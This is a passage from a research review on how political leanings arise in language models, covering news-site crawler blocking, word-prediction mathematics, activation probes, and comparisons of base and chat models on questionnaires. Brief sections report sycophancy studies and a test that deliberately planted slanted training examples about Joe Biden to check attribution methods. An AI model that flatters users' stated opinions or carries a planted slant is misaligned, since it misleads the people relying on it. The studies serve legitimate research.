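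Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 of the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Among the largest domains, the share of news text from sites that fully banned at least one AI-related crawler rose from 3% to nearly 45% in the year to April 2024. Forums and social media were the other main contributors to the rise in restrictions. Across whole corpora, the restricted share was only 5–7%, because small sites rarely banned crawlers. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect the bans to shift towards company websites and online shops.

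At the end of 2023, 48% of the top news publishers in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, as did 57% of traditional newspapers, according to Nieman Lab's *Most big legacy news publishers across 10 countries are blocking OpenAI's crawlers* (2024). The underlying study, Fletcher's *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?* (2024), also cites a tracker of 1,156 news publishers, about three-quarters of them American, that found similar rates. By January 2026, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler, according to Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026). *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites it covered blocked Common Crawl's crawler, which matters most for open corpora.

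The bans are politically uneven. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets to slant ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and about 15,200 websites to the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them.

| Group of sites | Share blocking OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
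| Sites with a politically mixed audience | 18.5% |
| Sites with a strongly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
| Sites with a strongly Republican audience | 7.0% |

Sites in the political middle block AI crawlers most often, whether sites are classified by outlet ratings or by audience. By outlet ratings, left-leaning sites block almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, but by audience the two sides barely differ. The audience measure covers many sites that are not news outlets, and its partisan groups include only sites with very one-sided audiences. beSpacific's *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots* summarises data that fit the outlet ratings better, in which more than 88% of top-ranked American news outlets blocked AI crawlers but right-wing outlets did so far less often.

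*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file ban at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites that ban Common Crawl's crawler rose from 5% in September 2023 to 48% in May 2025. But robots.txt files don't show all blocking. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages while posing as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused.

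### Which way blocking pushes a corpus

Mainstream news outlets lean left more often than right, at least on Ceron and colleagues' list, so their withdrawal should shift a corpus slightly to the right. The size of the shift depends on how much of the corpus's partisan text comes from news outlets. In Dolma 3, the 94 outlets on the list supply only about a fifth of the partisan text.

If these outlets withdrew their pages at the rates in the table (19.6% for left-leaning outlets and 4.1% for right-leaning ones), and each document shared its outlet's lean, the left-to-right ratio in Dolma 3 would fall from 1.77 to about 1.68. The real shift could be larger because the biggest outlets block more often than average. But even if every left-leaning outlet on the list disappeared and every right-leaning one stayed, the ratio would be at least 1.27. Blocking by these outlets therefore cannot explain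 why models lean left, and is unlikely to cancel the lean.

The loss of neutral reporting may be more important. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They do not claim that blocking caused the rise. Their discussion section gives much larger increases, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. These do not match their main results, so the size of the change is uncertain.

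Blocking a crawler has less effect on older text, because it does not remove pages from existing archives. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers can still use those copies, so a model's training data may include mainstream coverage of the 2016 election but much less of the 2024 election.

Licences restore some access, but only for the company that pays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name six newspapers that admit OpenAI's crawlers but ban other crawlers: the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde. The first four are conservative or centre-right, so on this very small sample OpenAI's licences would add to the rightward push. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a consultancy's study of large publishers, counts 30 commercial relationships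 involving AI or AI search, and reports that 39 publishers fully block OpenAI's training crawler but only 16 block its search crawler. Many publishers apparently want chatbots to find their articles without training on them, so a licence is poor evidence that the text entered a pretraining corpus.

News text can also enter a corpus through reposts. If one newspaper blocks crawlers, an agency report it published may still be collected from another site, and one copy is enough because deduplication would have removed the rest anyway. Exclusive articles are more likely to survive as extracts on blogs and forums, surrounded by other people's commentary. If partisan sites do most of the quoting, the facts will reach the corpus with a partisan frame. How often this happens is unclear.

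News and forum text used to be available through copies in the Internet Archive as well, but publishers are restricting what the archive can collect. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites and Reddit block a crawler commonly used for the archive. More than 340 local American news sites also limit the archive's access, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

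### What news and forums contribute

News gives a model its coverage of political issues and the words each side uses to discuss them. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb, "immigrant" tends to appear with "detention" on sites Democrats share and with "illegal" on sites Republicans share. "Transgender" appears with "rights" on the Democratic side and with "children" and "school" on the Republican side.

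Forums supply more argument between people than news does, and more of people's attitudes to work, family, religion and one another. A count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would miss much of this, because someone who complains about a landlord or gives marriage advice may reveal social attitudes without mentioning a party or a policy. Casual conversation alone made up about 15% of the neutral documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled.

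Connecting either kind of text to a particular answer from a model is much harder. Dodge and colleagues came fairly close to doing so for an ethnic bias. They asked a question-answering model built on C4 to choose between people of different ethnicities in 294,000 questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. This suggests that the choice of news sources could affect the bias, but Dodge and colleagues did not train a second model on a different mix of sources to test this.

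## How word prediction turns text into a default opinion

Pretraining only lowers a model's next-token loss, the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens). It includes no step for choosing an opinion.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that describe the same policy and then say either "I agree" (57 passages) or "I disagree" (43 passages). If the model gives agreement a probability of p, these passages add −57 log p − 43 log(1 − p) to the loss. That sum is smallest when 57/p = 43/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.57. With more than two possible continuations, the loss is still lowest when each token's probability equals the share of cases in which it followed that context.

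Exaggerating the majority view raises the loss. If 57% of passages take that view, the average loss per passage, using natural logarithms, is 0.68 for a model that gives it a probability of 0.57 and 1.05 for one that gives it 0.90. Minimizing the loss therefore does not push a model to be more one-sided than its training text, so if a chatbot is more one-sided, the difference must have another cause.

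A context longer than a few words usually occurs only once in the training data, so the model cannot rely on counts of which words came next. It has to generalise from passages that resemble the prompt in subject, tone or apparent author, which is why the way a user asks a question can change the answer.

### A mixture of authors

One way to describe this is to treat a base model as a mixture of kinds of author:

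P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | kind) × P(kind | prompt)

The sum is over kinds of author. In each term, the first factor is how often that kind of author gives the answer, and the second is the probability, given the prompt, that that kind of author is writing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Expository writers, such as encyclopedia editors, agree with some policy 75% of the time, and forum posters agree 45% of the time. If a prompt gives no clue about the author, and expository writers make up 40% of the relevant text, the model should agree 57% of the time:

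0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.57

Now suppose the prompt is a polite request followed by the opening of a careful, impersonal reply. Forum posters rarely write like that, so the share for expository writers rises to 90%:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.72

By Bayes' rule, a prompt raises the probability that its writer is an expository writer rather than a forum poster from 40% to 90% if expository writers produce text like it 13.5 times as often as forum posters do. That ratio seems plausible for a distinctive style. The prompt contains no political instruction, and nobody has changed the corpus.

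Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes how chatbots put every question into a dialogue. The user's request fills one side and the model writes the Assistant's side, even before post-training. Much of the web text closest to such a dialogue probably comes from reference works, official advice pages and help sites. Recent crawls also contain answers from earlier chatbots, which would reflect those chatbots' political leanings.

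The mixture formula is a rule of probability, but it describes language models only if the kinds are reasonably stable and prompts shift the weights between them. The direction of the shift in the example depends only on the invented figures. If expository writers were the more conservative group, the same prompt would move the answer to the right.

### How sampling sharpens a preference

A model's output is a set of probabilities, and the software that runs it still has to choose a token. Most systems choose at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two possible answers, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and at 0.5 the 72% in the example becomes about 87%:

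0.72² / (0.72² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.87

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model agrees 100% of the time, and would do so even if the underlying preference were only 57%. A model with a 57% preference for the left-leaning answer on each of 30 questions would therefore give 30 left-leaning answers. In this way, a modest tilt in the text, to the left or right, can become a firm default.

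In a longer answer, the model samples one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next. If the first word is "Yes", the rest of the answer will usually support it. A small difference in probability at the first word can therefore determine the stance of several paragraphs.

A political test run at temperature 0 can show which side a model favours on a question, but very little about how strongly. Xu and colleagues sampled each model at a temperature of 1 when they compared its views on Supreme Court cases with its corpus, so their results preserve differences between weak and strong preferences.

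### Political perspective inside models

If models sort text by kind of author, their activations, the numbers they compute while processing a text, should carry information about the author's politics. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) tests this in three small chat models. The researchers asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists derive from votes.

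For the best heads, the rank correlation between predicted and actual positions was about 0.85 among politicians left out of the fitting. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall. The 0.85 correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the two parties barely overlap on the scale. A probe that could tell Democrats from Republicans but ordered the members of each party at random would still score about 0.75.

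In a more convincing test, Kim and colleagues asked the models to write statements as 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The probes' predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at between 0.72 and 0.80. The models apparently place senators and newspapers on a common political scale. The mixture account would suggest this, though a continuous scale is a better description than a short list of kinds. The direction the probes found also affects what a model writes, because when the researchers pushed the activations along it, the models' essays on nine policy issues moved the same way.

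Those prompts named the speaker, which makes it easy to infer a position. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used only the text of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the author's party, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its activations, given one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet, ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. These measures are not directly comparable, since many congressional tweets contain no politics, but the model's activations seem to contain more information about an author's politics than its answers show.

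Tam also changed the activations while the model was completing sentences. When pushed to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and when pushed to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". This steering did not always work, since a push to the right on "Repealing Obamacare would" still produced opposition to repeal, but with medical associations cited as the authorities. After the partisan direction was removed, some completions had a conservative framing and others had a liberal one. Tam suggests that any overall lean may be spread throughout the model instead of lying along one direction.

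A political direction in a model's activations is good evidence that the model can write from many positions, but it doesn't reliably show which one the model takes when nobody specifies one. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam found that the chat version's activations fell almost entirely on the Republican side of the same probe while its text remained balanced.

### When the voices form

Studies of chat models cannot show when these representations arose. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of four character traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) in 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. For each trait, they had every checkpoint continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character without it, then took the difference between the average activations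 for the two sets.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 12 billion tokens, although the direction for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil. The early directions changed considerably later in training, but adding them to the finished chat model still made it express the corresponding traits. This supports the selection account. Political voices may well form in the same way, but they could take longer because they depend on knowledge of parties and policies.

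*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers far more models, with 504 pretraining checkpoints from 30 model lineages, and points to a larger role for later training. It tracks models' moral verdicts and how those verdicts change when a user states an opinion. In most of the lineages with a checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the pattern of responses to stated opinions first passed half its final level at that stage. A model can therefore develop the abilities behind a behaviour well before it regularly shows that behaviour. Neither study covered politics. Researchers could find out when a political tilt appears, and whether it grows gradually, by putting the same policy questions to successive checkpoints of an open model, which would take fairly little compute.

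### Which parties' texts models predict best

The loss also allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure how well a base model predicts text by different political groups. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did this with party manifestos. Their main idea is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(text))

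Here L is the number of tokens, and a lower value means the text was more predictable. To compare party families, they measured the same log-probability per character and used texts of similar lengths. They ranked five families in each of ten languages and averaged the ranks, so a family would score 4 if its texts were the best predicted in every language and 0 if they were the worst predicted in every language.

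| Party family | Average rank score across five base models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–2.6 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.8–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.6–1.9 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.7 |

Social democratic manifestos have the lowest perplexity, but conservative ones come second, ahead of those from liberals and the parties furthest to the left. This looks more like a preference for large established parties than for the left, perhaps because such parties write much like the official and expository prose that fills web corpora. Low perplexity does not mean agreement, since a model may predict a manifesto well just because the text is full of clichés.

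### Larger models and sentiment towards politicians

Larger models usually reach a lower loss, so their probabilities should come closer to the frequencies in their training text. If the text leans one way, a larger model should pick up more of that lean. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) found a similar pattern in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, in six languages, and asked seven chat models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. Only the name changed within each sentence, so the answer should have stayed the same.

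The politician's name affected the answer in every combination of model and language. On average, the models judged sentences more favourably when they named a left, centre-left or centrist politician, and less favourably when they named a right-wing or far-right one. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Qwen-72B and Llama 3 70B showed stronger biases than the 7B and 8B models from the same families, and Qwen-72B's answers also agreed more across languages than those of the smaller Qwen model. Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers substituted invented names that matched the politicians' gender, birth year and country, so the models were evidently responding to what they had learned about particular people.

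Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that training data caused the bias and that larger models absorb more of the data's implicit patterns, but the researchers could not inspect that data. The study's design also has weaknesses. They ran every model at temperature 0, so a slight change in probability could flip a label. Their prompt included nine worked examples, one of which labelled a sentence about Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, as negative. The list of politicians also includes Adolf Hitler, who received the lowest sentiment score, and hostile text about Hitler is not evidence of left-wing bias. However, a few notorious names cannot explain the whole result, because the statistical tests compared ranks, on which extreme scores have little effect.

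The pattern extends to political questionnaires. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models consistently shifted towards left-wing, socially liberal positions. Questions in English produced the strongest lean, while questions in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian produced more centrist or right-leaning answers from some models. The mixture account predicts differences like these, since a question in Turkish makes a Turkish author more likely.

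A closer match to the training text can explain why larger models are more one-sided only until their probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. After that, a further fall in the loss should not make them more one-sided. Larger models also tend to follow instructions better and may go through different post-training, so comparisons of finished chatbots cannot isolate the effect of size. Comparing base models of different sizes trained on the same corpus would be a cleaner test.

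### Tracing answers to documents

Ideally, researchers would trace a political answer to the documents responsible. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of three OLMo models (about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest) for word-for-word matches with parts of an answer. Researchers can use it to find where a phrase occurs in the data, but not to establish that the model would have answered differently without those documents.

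*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports the nearest application to politics, a case study of moral reasoning by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Of the documents that matched the model's English answers, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. Random matches would give pretraining almost the same share, because it supplies 97.4% of the training documents, so the 96.4% figure does not settle the matter in its favour. Post-training supplies only about 0.05% of the documents, so its 2.8% share of the matches is roughly fifty times what chance would produce. This may mean that post-training strongly influences the answers, or only that assistants' replies tend to share phrases.

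Other methods estimate a document's influence, or how much the model's answer would change without that document in the training data. Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical, so these methods approximate the result. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), any single method may show only part of what influenced a model, and someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This is a danger in political disputes, where both sides would like to blame particular sources.

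The methods are easier to check when the researchers know the right answer in advance. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which they added 50 slanted examples about each of several targets, including Joe Biden, to a clean set of fine-tuning data. Training on these examples made the model more negative about the targets, so the researchers had a known cause to look for. Fifty examples in a small dataset are much easier to find than a slant spread across billions of web pages, and an opinion learned from such a slant may have no identifiable source.

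### Repetition, facts and other people's opinions

The training loss depends on how long a document is and how often it is repeated, which document counts ignore. A 2,000-token essay that appears four times in training counts as much as 80 comments of 100 tokens each. Repetition also affects factual answers. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) links differences in how models answer logically equivalent questions to how often the people or things involved appear in the pretraining data.

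The training loss has no term for persuasiveness. Good arguments might still have more effect than slogans that appear equally often, because learning a line of reasoning helps the model predict every other text that uses it, while learning a slogan mainly helps it predict that slogan. This is speculative, and counting documents could not show whether it happens.

Factual content probably matters more. A model that has learned from neutral text how carbon dioxide warms the planet may be more likely to favour cutting emissions. Gurgurov and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that training data reflect an academic or expert consensus that matches progressive views on various issues. If this explains much of the leaning, removing partisan articles from a corpus would change the model's answers little.

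A model can also learn an opinion as something other people hold. A left-leaning article that quotes a Republican senator at length teaches the model what Republicans say. In the mixture formula, this mainly changes P(answer | kind) for conservative speakers, and it may have little effect on the default answer. Tam's experiments fit this view, because pushing the model to the right often led it to invent quotations from real conservatives or cite a libertarian think tank. But a model can also adopt opinions that its training text only reports. One planted example in *f-INE* lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives and attributes criticism of them to unnamed critics, and training on examples like it made the model more negative about Biden.

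## Base models compared with their chat versions

If a model's political leaning comes from pretraining, its base version should already have that leaning. Several research groups have tested this by giving base models and their chat versions the same political material. On questionnaires, base models score near the centre and chat versions score clearly to the left, which seems to support the view that post-training adds the leaning. Studies that use other methods find either a mild left lean in base models as well or almost no political difference between the two versions. Much of this disagreement comes from how the leaning is measured, because base models are very bad at answering questionnaires.

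### Questionnaire results

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Each chat model took each test ten times. One of the tests, the Political Compass Test, scores people from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests, although the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. The base models scored very close to the centre on most tests, and on the four tests with two axes their scores were mostly indistinguishable from the scores random answers would produce.

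Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used a more careful questionnaire. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. GPT-4 then wrote two further versions of each statement, one with the same meaning in different words and one with the opposite politics. With ten ways of asking for a response, each model saw every statement in 30 forms. The score was:

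political score = (net agreement with right-leaning statements − net agreement with left-leaning statements) / 2

Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and the score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score 0. The four base models, from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, scored around 0, and the chat versions in all three families scored further left. The most left-leaning chat models were about halfway from 0 to −1. GPT-4 was close to the centre despite its post-training, so post-training need not leave a model with a strong lean.

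The most recent comparison, by Aldahoul and colleagues, used policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and placed the models on the same scale as the voters. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The table gives the base models' scores and how far the chat versions moved to the left. Except for Llama's 2022 score, the base scores are estimates calculated from the shifts and the published range of chat scores.

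| Model | Base score, 2022 | Shift, 2022 | Base score, 2024 | Shift, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about +0.7 | −3.4 | +0.3 to +1.2 | −3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | about +0.2 | −2.9 | −0.3 to +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 to −0.2 | −1.6 |

All three chat versions scored about −2.75 on the 2022 survey and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 survey, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53. Post-training therefore gave three rather different base models almost the same scores, close to those of strong Democrats.

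Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan pattern or substantially amplifies it. If post-training introduces the leaning, the pretraining corpus hardly matters, but if it amplifies a leaning that was already there, the direction comes from the corpus. Post-training seems to have introduced the leaning in Qwen and Falcon. In Llama, it more likely amplified one, at least on the 2022 survey, where the base version's score was already more than halfway from 0 to that of strong Democrats. Llama is also by far the largest of the three models, and a larger base model may just be better at answering questions. On the 2024 survey, though, the same base model was less than halfway there, so its 2022 score is weak evidence for any conclusion.

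### How far to trust the questionnaires

Doubts about political questionnaires apply to chat models too. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten chat models without such a prompt, even the most compliant model failed to choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions, and several GPT models never chose one.

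Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When told to state its opinion, rather than asked how it perceived each proposition, GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social scale. This shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. Across ten wordings that meant the same thing, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, when asked for its "thoughts", it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

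Rozado objects to comparing the models' test results to a spinning arrow, because the results keep pointing in roughly the same direction. Across repeated tests with randomly chosen wordings, the models' scores typically varied by about 8%. The results of Röttger and colleagues are compatible with this, since the two models they tested for rewording stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. For chat models, the questionnaires seem to measure the direction of a political lean fairly well but its size poorly.

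Newer chat models may also give steadier answers when a prompt is reworded. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt in several ways, and agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 across 33 models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chat versions' lean also shows up when they don't have to choose an option. Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five other chat models. Three judge models classified more answers as liberal than conservative for all five models and for the original ChatGPT answers, by margins of 6 to 24 percentage points. However, the judges often disagreed with one another, and most answers were neutral.

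For base models, the direction of the lean is unreliable. Faulborn and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when the prompt was "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". Its average over all ten prompts was near 0, but a researcher using only one prompt could have reported a lean in either direction. The chat versions, other than GPT-3.5, were much less sensitive to the prompt.

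Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested this more thoroughly on over thirty open models. They used professionally translated questions from the European Values Study, with five possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They asked each question in 5,760 ways, combining all 120 orders of the answers with eight languages, letters or numbers as labels, and three ways of ending the prompt. They then recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. Random choice would give about 20%, and they required at least 40% for further study. Only seven models met this threshold on the first ten questions, all of them chat versions.

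Even the most consistent of these models, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer only 59% of the time. Its consistency depended on the question. It nearly always took the same side on whether employers should favour men over women, but its answers on whether work should come before leisure were split almost evenly between agreement, neutrality and disagreement. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between languages rather than noise.

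Labat and colleagues took the answer label to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. This method does not require coherent replies, so rambling text cannot be the only reason the base models failed. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues had earlier compared such probabilities with Americans' answers to the same questions in Pew Research surveys. This keeps more information than a single answer, but Labat and colleagues point out that it assumes a model's probabilities are comparable with the spread of opinion in a population.

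### Why a central score may be noise

Random answers to a balanced questionnaire produce, on average, a score at the centre. If a base model sometimes answers at random, its measured stance will be closer to the centre than the stance it takes when it responds to the questions.

Suppose a base model supports a policy with a stance of +0.5 whenever it answers coherently, on a scale from −1 to +1. It answers coherently a fifth of the time and at random otherwise. Its measured stance is then:

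0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1

Now suppose post-training teaches the model to answer coherently 90% of the time without changing its underlying stance. The measured stance rises to 0.45, so a researcher comparing the two versions would see a large move towards supporting the policy.

A measured stance of 0.1 is also hard to tell from 0. If each answer counts as +1 or −1, the average of 46 answers has a standard error of about 0.15, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 400 independent answers. Repeating the same questions helps only if the model's mistakes differ each time.

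Base models are quite incoherent: in Rozado's 2024 study, 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for chat models. When Rozado removed the closing phrase that nudged models to choose an answer and changed two technical settings, the figures rose to 60% and 20%. The two kinds of model also fail differently. Röttger and colleagues read 100 invalid replies from chat models and found that 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% presented arguments for both sides. Invalid replies from base models are more often text that strays from the question.

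Rozado repeated a question up to ten times until a classifier detected a valid answer. For base models, the classifier's output matched Rozado's own reading of the replies only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models, so some of the replies counted in the base models' scores were probably not valid answers. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive and raises the possibility that the leaning comes from the pretraining corpus but becomes visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

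This effect can be estimated for the Political Compass Test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Under their formula, random answers score 0 on average on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging ten attempts would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.6. A base model with the same economic views as Rozado's average chat model, but answering coherently only a fifth of the time, would score about −0.7. That is only slightly more than one standard deviation from zero, so the base models could have much the same views as the chat versions and still score near zero on this axis. The social axis is less noisy. The same model would score about −0.8 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a lean would be easier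 to detect.

Debevc and colleagues warn against reading scores near 0 as centrism. They gave the test to eight chat models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and hundreds of prompt variations, and recorded how often a model's most likely answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction. The rate was about 50% for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which is what answering without regard to the question would give, and about 70% for the largest Gemma model. The smallest model also stayed near the centre when the prompt told it to answer as a left-winger or a right-winger, so its score evidently did not reflect a balanced political position. The same reasoning applies to base models, which are usually worse at following a prompt.

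Noise can push a score away from the centre. With the test's usual order of answers, a model that always chose the first option would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.4 on the social axis, which would make it look strongly authoritarian. The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose the first option when Aldahoul and colleagues tested it. It supported every policy when they listed "Support" first and opposed every policy when they listed "Oppose" first. They left it out of their comparison.

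The answers from the three base models they kept are harder to dismiss as random. On more than 85% of questions, each model gave the same usual answer in both orders, whereas random choices would have matched only about half the time. This is the best questionnaire evidence that some base models lack a consistent leaning. However, a model that supported whatever policy the question proposed would also pass this check, and would end up near the centre on a survey that mixed liberal and conservative proposals. Reversing the proposals, as Faulborn and colleagues did, would detect this.

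Aldahoul and colleagues also found that the base models mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter, whereas the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The selection account predicts this, since a base model can write in the voices of many different people. But random answers and a tendency to say yes would produce the same mixture.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by measuring how much each base model's score changes with the respondent's stated politics. One set of prompts would introduce the respondent as a committed Democrat, another would introduce a committed Republican, and a third would leave the politics unstated. A score of −0.08 on the third set would be a strong lean for a model that scored −0.1 and +0.1 on the first two, but close to neutral for one that scored −0.8 and +0.8.

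### Vocabulary, policy proposals and sentiment

Base models are much better at writing text than at choosing between options, so it makes sense to look for a political lean in their writing. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) did this with 20 chat models and six base models. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short commentaries on each of 290 public figures, including senators, judges, journalists and foreign leaders.

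The first measure was vocabulary. Rozado searched congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022 for two-word phrases that one party used far more than the other, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "southern border" and "job creators" for Republicans. Using 1,000 phrases for each party, Rozado calculated whether a model's phrase frequencies were closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. The method's results for a million news articles from 48 outlets agreed well with independent ratings of the outlets' slant (r = 0.80). For the other two measures, GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the commentaries as positive, neutral or negative about the person.

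The chat models leaned left on all three measures, and the base models leaned the same way but more mildly. Rozado also gave the base models three political orientation tests, with some worked examples of how to answer, and they again scored near the centre. On the four measures combined, all six base models were less biased than the least biased chat model, though on average they were still slightly left of centre.

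One would expect this pattern if the base models had a real lean that the tests were too noisy to detect. It also agrees with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the base version of Olmo 3 took mostly left-leaning stances. But each of the three measures has a problem with its zero point.

The vocabulary measure may make a politically neutral model look slightly Democratic. Rozado also tested RightwingGPT, a model fine-tuned on conservative text, and it used Republican phrases only slightly more often than Democratic ones. LeftwingGPT, its left-wing counterpart, used Democratic phrases far more often than Republican ones. One possible explanation is that Democratic phrases like "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican phrases like "fiscal year".

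The policy recommendation measure may also be skewed, because a prompt asking how the United States could refine its housing policy invites proposals for government action, which a classifier may well label left-leaning. A conservative who thought the government should do less would find the question awkward to answer. The sentiment measure depends on which people are on the list, since a politician in a scandal will attract negative text whatever the writer's politics. The three measures also draw on the same two collections of text, so they are less independent than three separate experiments would be.

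Rozado notes that base models often produce muddled text, which would weaken any measured lean. If this noise is politically balanced, it can shrink a left lean but not create one, so the base models' true lean could be larger than measured. The difference between the base and chat versions would then be partly an artefact, as in the questionnaires. The direction of the result is fairly believable because three measures with different weaknesses agree on it, but the claim that the lean in base models is mild is much less certain.

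### How well each version predicts party texts

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Researchers can calculate it the same way for a base model and its chat version, without using questionnaires or classifiers or requiring either model to follow instructions. Lerner and Yvon used it to rank party manifestos and found that base models predict social democratic texts best and nationalist ones worst. They also ran the same tests on the chat versions of their five base models.

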